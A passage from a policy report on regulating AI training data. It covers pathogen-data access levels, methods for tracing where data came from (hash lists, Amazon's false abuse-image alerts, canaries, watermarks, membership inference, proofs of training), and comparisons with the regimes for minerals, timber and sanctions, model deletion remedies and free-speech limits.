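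The five-level proposal would control only new data. Most of the sequences needed to restore a filtered protein model's missing capabilities are already public and would remain so. The proposal would do more to limit capabilities that depend on experiments nobody has done yet. How much it would protect against those depends on whether future models need such experiments or can learn enough from the sequences already online.

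### The objection from open science

Restrictions on data can also slow research that saves lives. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies the five levels to the start of the pandemic. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to choose vaccine candidates. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March.

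Much of that early work might have fallen under level 3 or 4. The outbreak exception would have covered it eventually, but an expert panel would first have had to decide that the outbreak was serious enough, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread. If access had taken two months, a request made on the day the genome appeared would have succeeded around the time of the WHO's announcement. The blog post nevertheless supports the five-level framework and recommends an exception that works quickly.

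Bloomfield and colleagues reply that most biological data would stay open and that qualified scientists could still use the rest. Pannu told Axios that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet", where nobody can track who downloads it. The group adds that rules written in advance would probably be better than ones governments improvise after a scare. The framework's guaranteed deadlines and right of appeal would also prevent some of the delays scientists now complain about.

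This is a good answer for ordinary research, where a week's wait for approval seldom matters. It is weaker for the first weeks of an outbreak, when laboratories that have never applied for access may need the data. Governments could make the exception automatic, for instance whenever a country reports an unknown virus to the WHO, and let the panel decide later whether to restore the restrictions. But nobody can recall data once it is on the open web, so anything scientists published during a false alarm would remain available for training.

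## Testing where data came from

An inspector who distrusts a supplier's papers can examine the data itself or test the model trained on it. Laboratories can trace some timber by its isotopes, but text carries no physical trace of its source, and a reseller can reword it at almost no cost. Most reliable tests therefore need something prepared in advance, such as a list of known files or a mark that the owner hid in the text.

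### Lists of known files

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. A lab can compare the hashes of its pictures with a list of hashes of known abuse images without anyone opening the pictures. With an ordinary hash, changing one pixel changes the whole code. Perceptual hashes stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so the lab must decide how similar two hashes have to be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

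The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) keeps a list of image hashes. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. This review should keep mistakes in the list rare, but loose matching can still produce many false matches.

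### Amazon's million alerts

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of publicly available files before training its models. It removed 1,098,047 possible abuse images and reported them to NCMEC without having a person check them first. The reports contained almost nothing an investigator could use. NCMEC told Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, that they lacked even the flagged file and its hash.

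In July 2025 the New York Times reported, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports, ticking the one box on NCMEC's form marked "Generative AI". Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that the newspaper ran a small correction the next day, saying that the total also included attempts to create such images. The corrected description still did not fit Amazon's reports.

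The explanation came in January 2026, when a Bloomberg story, republished as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, reported that none of Amazon's alerts concerned AI-generated images. Amazon's tool had been checking training data for known photographs of real victims. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn urged the centre to redesign its form. She and Techdirt at first described all the flagged files as known abuse images, although Amazon had told Bloomberg that its deliberately loose threshold produced "a high percentage of false positives".

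Amazon (2026) disclosed that percentage in a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April. Human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 abuse images. The other 1,093,671 alerts, or 99.60 per cent, were false, and Amazon retracted them.

Only one alert in 251 was correct, even though the tool was seldom wrong about any given file. Amazon says only that it scanned "billions" of files. If it scanned two billion, the tool wrongly flagged about one innocent file in 1,800. Real abuse images were so rare, at about one confirmed file in 457,000, that false alerts still far outnumbered correct ones. Any search for very rare material has this problem, including a search for instructions on growing dangerous viruses.

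A rule that treated every alert as notice that the lab held an illegal file would have given Amazon more than a million false notices of abuse images. A single alert had a 0.4 per cent chance of being right, far below the "high probability" that wilful blindness requires. But with a million alerts, it was practically certain that some were right, so a lab that kept the whole flagged set and trained on it could not plausibly claim it thought the set was clean.

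Reviewing all 1,098,047 alerts at one minute each would take about 18,300 hours, or nine years of full-time work, and reviewers would spend about four hours on false alerts for each image they confirmed. Deleting every flagged file would remove only a tiny share of the collection. A rule could therefore require labs to delete a file as soon as it is flagged, but treat them as knowing about an image only after a person has looked at it. If each alert counted as knowledge, labs would have a reason to tighten the threshold until the tool stopped raising alerts, and would miss more real images.

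Exact matching works on text too, if the inspector can search the whole corpus. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, needed documents that certain models had definitely not trained on. They indexed the models' entire training data, cut each candidate document into overlapping runs of 13 tokens, and rejected it if 20 per cent or more of the runs appeared in the index. The documents that passed still shared 5.31 per cent of their runs with the training data on average, so a small overlap is weak evidence that a model trained on a document.

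The subscription service in the earlier example could use the same search on the reseller's 50,000 legal answers. An answer copied word for word would share nearly all its runs of words with the original, however much other material the reseller had mixed in. A thorough rewrite would break most of those runs. Either the service would have to show its database to the lab or the lab would have to show its corpus to the service, unless both trusted a third party to compare them.

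### Marks planted in advance

An owner can make copying easier to prove by marking the data before releasing it. One such mark is a canary, a string inserted so that the owner can recognise it later. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Someone with access to the model's probabilities can later compare the probability it assigns to the true number with those it assigns to the alternatives.

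There are a billion possible numbers. If the model never saw the true number, the chance that this number is among the 1,000 the model rates most likely is at most one in a million. In general, the chance of a false accusation is at most *k*/*N*, where *k* is the lowest rank that the owner accepts as proof and *N* is the number of possibilities. This limit holds however the lab trained its model, because it depends only on the publisher having picked the number at random.

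Numbers are easy to add, but a program that strips footers from web pages would delete them, and so would a rewrite. A model may also have been trained on the number once and retained no trace of it, so a test that finds nothing does not prove that the lab didn't use the text. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries that steer a text's topic as well as its wording, and gives them an AUC above 0.86 even after a full paraphrase. AUC is the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen text from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. But the paper takes its canaries' strength from earlier studies, so the 0.86 figure may be closer to a projection than a measurement.

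A watermark is spread through a text's choice of words. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), the data's owner has a language model rephrase every item, guided by a secret key, and publishes only the rephrased version. The owner later asks a suspect model questions and checks whether, at points where several words would have fitted, its choices agree with the key more often than chance would explain. The test needs only the model's answers and is meant for models fine-tuned on the marked data.

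In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2025) detected their watermark even when the marked text was mixed with so much other text that it made up less than 0.001 per cent of the training corpus. Their test needs the model's probabilities, which a lab may not provide. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a test that does not need them and has a provable limit on false accusations. In fine-tuning experiments on four models, its marks remained detectable when the developer used only part of the dataset or lightly edited the text. Detection would be harder if a reseller had another model rewrite all of the text.

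Watermarks don't help the owners of books and articles already in circulation. They also suit some owners better than others. A company that sells exam questions may not mind a machine rephrasing them to add a watermark, but a novelist would.

Decoy records are invented entries placed among genuine ones. Reddit's test post, which only Google's crawler could reach, was a decoy. The subscription service could add answers about court cases that never happened. If 100 of its 100,000 answers were decoys and a scraper copied 25,000 answers at random, it would copy about 25 decoys. Finding even a few in the reseller's corpus would be nearly conclusive evidence that the data came from the service, since no independent author would invent the same cases. An invented case can also remain recognizable after a paraphrase removes the original wording. However, the service's honest customers might rely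 on a decoy in court.

### Statistical tests on the finished model

If the owner planted nothing in the data and the lab will not open its corpus, a tester can examine only the model. Membership inference tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. A model usually predicts text it was trained on slightly better than similar text it wasn't, so the tester scores how well the model predicts the text and treats it as training data if the score passes a chosen threshold.

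Early results overstated how well these tests worked, because in some test sets the training texts could be told apart from the unseen texts without using a model. One popular test set, WikiMIA, took its training texts from Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and its unseen texts from pages dated after the start of 2023, so a program can separate them by looking for dates. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, wrote simple programs of this kind for eight published test sets and beat the best published result on all eight. On WikiMIA, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of the unseen texts, a program that checked only which words appeared identified 94.7 per cent of the training texts, compared with 43.2 per cent for the best published test that used a model. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in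 *SoK*, found the same flaw in six datasets.

The true signal that a model was trained on a particular text is weak. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons: a model is typically trained on each text only once, among an enormous number of others, and texts outside the training data share many phrases with those in it.

Shi and colleagues designed their benchmark to remove the shortcuts. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, and matched seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A program given only the words now scored 0.50, the same as guessing. They tried 18 membership tests on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the best two each averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of these two, among the simplest tests, compares how predictable a text is to the model with how far an ordinary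 compression program can shrink it. It scored 0.59 on texts from the main phase of training. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the texts again, scores moved by up to 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 gap between the best tests and guessing.

Dataset inference adds up the weak scores for a whole collection. Over 25,000 answers, chance errors largely cancel out, but a systematic difference between the suspect texts and the comparison texts remains and looks more convincing as the collection grows. The owner therefore needs comparison texts that are exactly the same kind as the suspect texts and that the model cannot have seen, and few owners keep any. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating them with a language model, but acknowledges that this can itself introduce a mismatch.

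*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version that needs only the model's written answers. It fails if the developer trained on fewer than half of the samples tested. It would therefore fail if the subscription service tested its full database of 100,000 answers, because the scraper took only a quarter of them.

Zhang and colleagues think that no test of this kind can prove that a commercial model was trained on a disputed text. Measuring the test's false positive rate would require knowing how the same model would have behaved without that text, and nobody outside the lab can retrain it to find out. Using unpublished drafts as comparison texts does not solve the problem, because other people quote an article once it is public, and the model may have learned its phrases from them. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a method that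 limits the share of wrong identifications in a set of documents, which would be more useful to a judge than a score for each document. Zhang and colleagues' objection would still apply to the extent that the method relies on unseen texts for comparison.

If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, it almost certainly trained on that passage or a copy of it. This kind of evidence requires no preparation, but most training text cannot be extracted this way, and a model trained on a paraphrase instead of the original has no original wording to reproduce.

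### Signed records and proofs of training

A supplier can digitally sign a file's hash together with a statement of where the file came from. This costs almost nothing, and it lets a buyer detect any later change to the file or the statement. The signature proves who made the statement but not that it is true. Alder's reseller could have signed its list of forty invented lawyers, much as smugglers obtained genuine tags for coltan from Rubaya.

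In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way for a lab to prove what data it had trained a model on. The lab would give a verifier its data, its code and copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier would re-run some stretches of training and check that they led from one saved copy to the next. A model briefly fits examples it has just seen unusually well, so the verifier would also look for this effect to help show whether the lab had trained on the listed data. The verifier needs to see the data and pay for the computing. If it re-ran one stretch in a hundred, it would usually miss an undeclared dataset used in a single stretch.

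A zero-knowledge proof allows someone to check a claim without seeing the information behind it. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, applied the idea to fine-tuning with LoRA, the method that trains a small set of adjustments:

1. The developer publishes a code computed from the dataset and its list of sources and licences, so that nobody can swap a file later without changing the code.
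2. It generates a proof for each training step, showing that the step used the committed data and followed the declared procedure.
3. It combines these into one certificate for the finished model.

The certificate is about 4 to 6 megabytes, and anyone can check it in under a fifth of a second. Producing it takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step, so a run of 10,000 steps would take roughly two to four days to prove. The resulting model was slightly worse at predicting text. The proof starts from a public model and does not cover the data used to train that model, and training a large model from scratch would require far more computing than these runs. The proof also does not cover anything that happened before the developer committed to the files. If a reseller had already paraphrased stolen answers and labelled them original, the developer could still produce a valid proof that it trained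 on answers labelled original.

The table compares these methods by what they need and what defeats them.

| Method | What the inspector needs | Main cost | If someone rewrites the data | If someone mixes it with other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash list | The files and a list of known ones | Reviewing false alerts | Catches altered pictures, not reworded text | Still works |
| Overlap search | The corpus and the owner's text | Indexing the corpus | Mostly fails | Still works |
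| Random number | The number and the model's probabilities | Small, but only before release | Fails if the number is gone | Fails if the model retained no trace |
| Watermark | The owner's key and the model's answers or probabilities | Rephrasing everything before release | Can survive light edits | Can work below 0.001% of the corpus |
| Decoy | The corpus, or a model that repeats the decoy | False entries for honest users | Works if the invented fact remains | Works if the copier took a decoy |
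| Membership or dataset inference | The model and comparable unseen text | Finding that text | Mostly fails | Weak, or needs half the dataset |
| Proof of training | The lab's cooperation | Slow computation | Cannot detect earlier rewriting | Covers only declared files |

### How a test changes the excuse of ignorance

The cheaper and more reliable a test is, the harder it is for a lab to explain why it skipped the test. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg that they too search their training data for abuse images. A court could conclude that a reasonable developer does so, and a lab that skipped the scan would then struggle to defend itself under a negligence rule. But whether the lab was wilfully blind would be as open to dispute as it was for Birch, unless the lab had switched off a routine scan for the one collection that worried its staff.

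A poor test can leave a lab worse off than no test, because a claimant could show a jury every alert, including the false ones. Suppose again that one in ten corpora of legal answers is copied. If an overlap search flags 90 per cent of copied corpora and 1 per cent of genuine ones, an alert raises the probability that a corpus is copied from 10 per cent to 91 per cent, and a lab that bought it anyway would have little defence. If a statistical test flags 60 per cent of copied corpora and 30 per cent of genuine ones, an alert raises the probability only to 18 per cent. Over 100 purchases, that test would produce about 33 alerts, 27 of them false.

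A lawyer might sensibly advise the lab not to run the weaker test. Skipping the better test would also protect the lab under a "reason to know" standard, because that standard depends on the information a lab already has. A rule that lists the tests a buyer must run would remove the choice of whether to test, provided it also protects a buyer who follows up an alert and finds nothing.

Labs have the same incentive to avoid keeping records of origin. In January 2026 Amazon said it could not give NCMEC more detail because of how it had sourced the data. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) relays NCMEC's account that an Amazon representative described the systems as "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content or the associated user. This resembles Cedar's refusal of the source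 list, but Amazon may have had privacy reasons for not keeping the information. It had also chosen to scan the data and had reported far too much, which a company trying not to know would be unlikely to do.

Amazon recovered some of the missing information. By April it had given NCMEC web addresses, where available, for the confirmed images. By August people were checking alerts before Amazon reported them, and its reports included source addresses, file names and the files themselves, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). The law did not require that level of detail, and Amazon added it after the committee's chairman began asking questions.

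## What the three regimes offer a rule on training data

A rule on training data could borrow from each of the rules for minerals, timber and sanctions. The table compares the three regimes, combining American and European rules for minerals and for timber.

| | Minerals | Timber | Sanctions and export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A product needs one of four minerals (US), or a company imports them in volume (EU) | Trading in illegally felled wood (US), or putting wood on the market (EU) | A dealing with a restricted party, country or use |
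| Who is bound | Listed companies (US), importers (EU) | Importers and later buyers; in the EU, mainly the first seller | American companies and individuals, and exporters |
| Chokepoint | Smelters | The first importer | Banks and exporters |
| Knowledge standard | A duty to ask, whatever the company suspects | Due care, but even a careful importer can lose the wood (US) | None for sanctions; awareness of a high probability for many export controls |
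| Record | Supplier questionnaires, smelter lists, a yearly report | Species and country of harvest, plus plot coordinates under the new EU rules | Ownership checks, answers to red flags, licences |
| Penalty | Little in practice (US), orders to correct (EU) | Forfeiture, fines, prison | Fines of up to twice the deal's value or more, prison if wilful |
| Usual evasion | False tags on smuggled ore | Genuine permits for trees that do not exist | Front companies and resale through third countries |

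In all three trades, evasion usually happens before the main check, so the papers already agree with one another when a smelter, importer or bank sees them.

### How data differs from goods

Two of the better tools against illegal timber, quantity checks and forfeiture, work less well for data because it costs almost nothing to copy. A logging permit covers a fixed volume of wood, so an investigator can spot an importer that has bought more than the permit allows. A data licence often has no such limit, and a reseller with the right permission can sell the same dataset a thousand times. Quantity checks help only where people made the data, because their working hours limit how much they can produce. Forfeiture deprives a company of its ebony, but a lab that surrenders a corpus may have backups, and the seller still has the original.

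After smelting, nobody can tell which mine tantalum came from, but every document in a merged corpus can keep a note of its source. If each note took 200 bytes, the notes for a billion documents would fit on one ordinary disk drive. A deduplication program could also record every place where it found a text before deleting the extra copies. Curators lose this information mostly because nobody requires them to keep it, and a law could change that.

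Rewriting defeats most tests of where a text came from, but a content filter may still catch reworded instructions for growing a virus. A rule on stolen data therefore has to rely more on suppliers' records than a rule on dangerous content does.

Customs officers can keep illegal timber off the market by seizing it even months after it was felled, but deleting or seizing a dataset after training does not remove what the model learned from it. The most useful checks on training data therefore come before training.

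### Where to check

Training is a little like smelting, because it is the last stage at which anyone can easily separate one source from another. Scraped, purchased and synthetic data all reach the lab, and few companies can afford to train the largest models. This makes the lab the best place for the main duty. But the lab may prefer not to know what is in its data, and thousands of smaller companies fine-tune models that others have published.

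Large vendors know things a lab can't discover from the files, such as whom they paid and what instructions they gave. If a vendor sells one corpus to nine labs, one check at the vendor can replace nine at the labs. But a duty on vendors wouldn't cover scraped data, and it would rely on dishonest vendors to check themselves.

Hosting sites could compare uploads with lists of known prohibited files and refuse datasets whose uploader doesn't state a source. Since a small number of datasets account for most of the unlicensed data in the licence audit, these checks would take little effort for the amount of data they covered. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* leaves these sites with little reason to run them unless a statute requires it. An uploader rejected by one site can also try another.

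Companies that rent out computing power see who their customers are and how many chips they use. They usually don't see the training data, and customers would object if they looked. The companies could ask anyone starting a very large training run to certify that they had checked their data. That would miss fine-tuning, which can restore what a filter removed and uses far too little computing power to reach any sensible threshold.

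A workable division of duties would require labs to check training data and vendors to hand over the records labs need. Hosting sites would scan for known files, and computing companies would only have to identify their largest customers.

### Whether to publish the list

OFAC publishes the names of sanctioned people so that banks know which customers to refuse. A public list of hazardous datasets would help people who want to misuse the data as well as those trying to avoid it. For example, someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous could use a list of the twenty papers most useful for doing so.

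Legislators could publish the categories of restricted data and keep the list of specific items confidential. Labs would then need a way to check their data against a list they cannot see. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. SecureDNA, a screening service for makers of synthetic DNA, uses related cryptography. It compares encrypted fragments of a customer's order with an encrypted database of hazards, so the service doesn't see the order and the manufacturer doesn't see the database.

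The same method would help with stolen data, because the subscription service and the lab in the earlier example could compare their texts without showing them to each other.

Even with private matching, someone who submitted a million virology papers one at a time could reconstruct much of the list from the results. The operator would have to admit only identified labs, limit the number of searches and look for suspicious patterns in them. Exact matching would also miss reworded documents, so labs would still need filters that classify documents by content.

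Secret lists are hard for outsiders to check. In 2021 Apple announced a private matching system to find known child-abuse images on iPhones before users uploaded them to its cloud service. Critics feared that governments would make Apple add other material to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. A list of hazardous data would need independent reviewers who could see it and an appeals process for scientists who object to an entry. It would be unfair to punish a lab for holding a document it could not have known was listed, so liability could begin when the lab ignores a match or fails to check its data against the list.

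### An illustration of the incentive to look

The choice of knowledge standard affects whether a lab gains by checking at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab is about to buy a corpus:

- The chance that the corpus is tainted, meaning that it contains data the law forbids the lab to use, is 0.1.
- A check costs $0.5 million and finds the taint, if there is any, with probability 0.8.
- If the check finds a taint, the lab drops the corpus and loses $5 million of value.
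- If the lab uses a tainted corpus, the regulator discovers it with probability 0.3, and the fine is $100 million.

Checking costs the lab $0.5 million plus an 8 per cent chance of losing $5 million, or $0.9 million on average. Under strict liability, a lab that doesn't check expects to pay $3 million in fines (0.1 × 0.3 × $100 million). A lab that checks still misses a fifth of tainted corpora, so it expects to pay $0.6 million. Checking saves $2.4 million in expected fines, which is more than the $0.9 million it costs.

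Now suppose the regulator must also prove that the lab was wilfully blind, and succeeds in one case out of ten. Suppose too that checking in good faith is a complete defence. A lab that doesn't check now expects to pay only $0.3 million. Checking would save it that amount but cost $0.9 million, so a lab that cared only about money would not check.

| Rule | Expected penalty without a check | Expected penalty with a check | Net gain from checking |
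|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $3.0m | $0.6m | $1.5m |
| Wilful blindness | $0.3m | $0 | –$0.6m |
| Wilful blindness, plus $5m for failing to check | $1.8m | $0 | $0.9m |
| Negligence, if courts always treat a missing check as negligent | $3.0m | $0 | $2.1m |

The third row adds a separate penalty for failing to check, which the regulator can impose even if the corpus turns out to be clean. This failure is easier to prove, because the lab either has a record of a check or does not. If the regulator discovers a missing check with probability 0.3, any penalty above $2 million makes checking worthwhile. Without this separate penalty, the fine for wilful blindness would have to exceed $300 million to have the same effect.

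The necessary penalty depends heavily on how often the regulator inspects. The EU's deforestation rules set a minimum inspection rate of 3 per cent for companies dealing in standard-risk goods. If the regulator inspected only that share of purchases, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million.

A rule that makes checking a defence has to set a standard for the check, because a penalty for failing to check doesn't ensure that the check is good. Suppose a lab could buy a superficial test that costs $50,000 and finds only a tenth of tainted corpora. Under the rule in the third row, this test would protect the lab from penalties at an average cost of $0.1 million, so the lab would prefer it to the better test. Under strict liability, the lab would choose the better test because it would still pay for every taint it missed.

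Strict liability works poorly on companies that can't pay the fine. If a start-up has only $20 million, checking saves it at most $0.48 million in expected fines, which is less than the check costs. A moderate penalty for failing to check would influence the start-up more than a fine it couldn't pay.

The example leaves out false alarms and damage to the lab's reputation. It also doesn't show that checking is good for everyone else. Each tainted corpus the check catches costs the lab about $11 million, including the value it gives up. Catching data that could help someone start an epidemic is worth that much, but catching a few thousand copied legal answers probably isn't.

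A sensible rule would therefore penalise labs that skip checks in every case, and use due care as the standard for stolen data, because inspecting data often doesn't reveal where it came from. Strict liability is easier to defend for a short list of hazardous material that labs can recognise. For both stolen and hazardous data, what the lab knew could affect the size of the penalty, as it does under American timber and sanctions law.

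### Fines, forfeiture and the deletion of models

A lab that is fined keeps its model, which may be worth far more than the fine. Since 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has often required companies to delete models they trained on unlawfully obtained or used data, a remedy called model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement.

The FTC first used it against Cambridge Analytica, which had taken personal information from Facebook users to target advertisements. Its 2021 case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company, led to a similar order. Everalbum had trained face-recognition software on users' photographs, and the FTC alleged that it had misled them about this. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete, within 90 days, any model "developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn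 statement. The company could keep material that it needed for pending litigation or that another law required it to preserve.

Later orders used similar wording against the former Weight Watchers company, the camera maker Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, among others. Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the remedy, first used against unlawfully collected data, has expanded to other harms. The Rite Aid case, for example, concerned a biased system that wrongly identified customers as criminals. The FTC has not always asked for models to be deleted. Amazon had unlawfully kept recordings of children's voices, but a 2023 order let it keep the models it had already trained and only restricted its future use of deleted recordings.

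Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful file is enough to require a model's deletion. He argues that this can be grossly disproportionate for a large model, though the existing orders were plausibly reasonable. He found no court ruling on the remedy and no statute specifically for it. Private claimants also seek deletion. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that contain its articles, relying on a general power in the Copyright Act to destroy things used to make infringing copies. A claimant with a small loss could use the threat of deletion to demand a large settlement.

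Wilf-Townsend would first ask roughly how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deleting the model is usually fair. Otherwise, a court should consider the defendant's culpability, the harm that would continue if the model survived, the hardship of deletion, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. He compares the problem to a building that mistakenly extends slightly over a neighbour's boundary. Courts often let the building stand and make its owner pay for the land.

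Under this test, a buyer's checks count in its favour. Wilf-Townsend points out that supply chains for training data are long and opaque, and that a lab may honestly believe a false account from its supplier. Alder, which was deceived about the legal answers, would probably keep its general-purpose chatbot and pay damages. A lab that knowingly built a whole legal research tool from the stolen answers might have to delete it.

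The model's value is a poor guide when the data is hazardous. A few thousand documents on dangerous viruses might add almost nothing to what a chatbot earns, yet give it a capability the law was meant to prevent. Courts would have to give more weight to the continuing harm. Because developers commonly save copies of a model during training, courts could also choose a less drastic remedy than deletion and order a lab that bought the virology corpus for fine-tuning to go back to the copy saved just before that stage. A rule could require labs to record when each purchased dataset entered training and to keep the last copy saved before then.

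Deletion has practical limits. The FTC relies largely on the company's sworn statement that it has complied, and a lab can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

The clearest example involving a recipient of someone else's data is Clarifai, a maker of face-recognition software. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai obtained photos and demographic data from the dating site OkCupid in 2014. Clarifai's founder had asked for the data, at a time when some OkCupid executives had invested in his company. The FTC said the transfer broke OkCupid's privacy policy and settled with OkCupid in March 2026. The FTC could not impose a fine for the alleged violations, and it didn't accuse Clarifai of anything. In April, Clarifai nevertheless certified that it had deleted three million photos, and told a member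 of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. This shows that deletion can extend to a recipient without proof of its guilt, at least if the recipient cooperates. But the deletion came twelve years after the transfer, and Clarifai did not say how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

The FTC may order deletion less often. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". The agency has also become more reluctant to regulate AI. Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking* reports that the FTC cited President Trump's AI Action Plan when it withdrew a 2024 order against an AI writing assistant that could produce false product reviews. A legislature that wants labs to expect deletion would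 do better to write the remedy and its limits into a statute than to rely on the FTC's general powers.

### What free-speech law allows

In the United States, a ban on acquiring or using certain data could violate the First Amendment. The most relevant precedent is the Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011). Pharmacies were selling records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. Data companies analysed the records, and drug manufacturers used the results to tailor their sales visits. Vermont prohibited pharmacies from selling the records or letting anyone use them for marketing, and prohibited manufacturers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented.

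The Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Vermont had argued that it was regulating a commodity, and another court had compared such records to beef jerky. Justice Kennedy replied that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". He didn't have to decide whether prescription records were speech, because the law singled out a type of message, marketing, and a type of speaker, drug manufacturers. Researchers, insurers and journalists could all use the same records. Vermont said it was protecting doctors' privacy, but the Court was unconvinced because almost anyone except a marketer could see the data.

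A law that barred AI labs from training on certain virology papers, but let everyone else read and sell them, would have a similar weakness, because it would select documents by subject and restrict one kind of user. The government could answer that it fears physical harm, whereas Vermont feared that doctors would be persuaded. It could also argue that training a model is conduct, not speech, but *Sorrell* doesn't settle that question. A court would probably still ask how much the ban achieves if the papers are on the open web.

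Kennedy also described a kind of law that would be easier to defend. He wrote that the case would have been quite different if Vermont had allowed the records to be sold or disclosed "in only a few narrow and well-justified circumstances", and gave the federal law on medical privacy as an example. The upper levels of the five-level proposal for pathogen data are closer to that model, because they would restrict access to approved users. The proposal also applies only to new data, so the government would not restrict what people can already read.

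The government has more freedom to restrict information it holds itself. In *Sorrell* the Court distinguished an earlier case about police records from a case in which a state restricts information already in private hands. Conditions on access to a federal biological database would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on privately owned data, though the earlier case did not decide how far such conditions can go.

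Rules on stolen data are safer because they apply whatever the data is about. A duty to identify suppliers and keep records also applies regardless of a document's message, but a requirement to publish those records could raise the same problem that defeated the "conflict free" label.

### One biology corpus under each regime

Suppose a reseller offers a lab 50,000 virology questions and answers for $5 million and says university scientists wrote them all. In fact, 2,000 of the answers contain unpublished measurements that an employee took from a secure research environment, and Congress has forbidden anyone to acquire such data. The lab notices that these answers cite no publications and asks where the measurements came from. The reseller says they came from "a private collaboration" and gives no names. The lab buys the corpus and trains on it.

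A rule based on the American minerals law would require the lab to inquire and publish a report. The lab could comply by reporting that it had asked the reseller and could not determine the origin of some of the data, and it would keep the corpus and the model. A rule based on the European minerals regulation would at least require the lab to respond to the risk, perhaps by suspending the purchase.

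Under a rule based on the Lacey Act, prosecutors would first have to prove that somebody took the measurements unlawfully, and then ask whether the company had taken due care. A company that employs biologists should have realised that unpublished measurements must come from some laboratory, so it would probably face a misdemeanour charge or a civil fine. It would lose the corpus even if it had been careful. The newer European timber rules would have required the company to have documents showing where each part came from before it used the data, and the regulator would not have to prove any theft.

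If the rule copied sanctions law, the lab would be liable as soon as it acquired the measurements, whatever it believed. On OFAC's scale, the maximum civil penalty for a $5 million purchase would be $10 million. If the lab reported itself and the regulator thought the case was not egregious, the base penalty would be $188,850. But accepting an evasive answer might count as reckless, which would raise the base penalty to $5 million even if the lab reported itself.

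If export-control guidance were applied to buyers, the missing citations would count as a red flag. The reseller's answer did not explain them, so the lab should have refused the corpus or asked the regulator and waited. By going ahead, it risked a finding that it knew the data was restricted. Of the American legal models, only this one sets out what the lab should do while it can still stop the purchase.

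None of these penalties reflects the harm the model could cause. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* notes that an infectious release can keep causing damage across borders without any further act by the laboratory responsible. It also argues that responsibility is hard to assign when several organisations share the work, because each knows only some of the relevant facts. Here the research environment knows what was stolen, the reseller knows who sold it, and the lab knows what its model can do. A rule could require the research environment to report the theft to a regulator, which could then add the stolen measurements to the private matching list before the lab trained on them.

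### The case for know-your-supplier duties

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, recommends that AI developers adopt "Know Your Supplier" checks. Developers would find out who owns a supplier and where it is registered, and look for signs of crime or foreign-government influence. They would also set security requirements in contracts and, where possible, have independent auditors examine suppliers. The report suggests borrowing checklists from banking, export-control compliance and cybersecurity.

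Sherman gives the example of a university website that offers public datasets. A developer should ask whether the university made the datasets or merely hosts them, and whether strangers can upload files. If they can, the developer can learn little about the data from the university's name.

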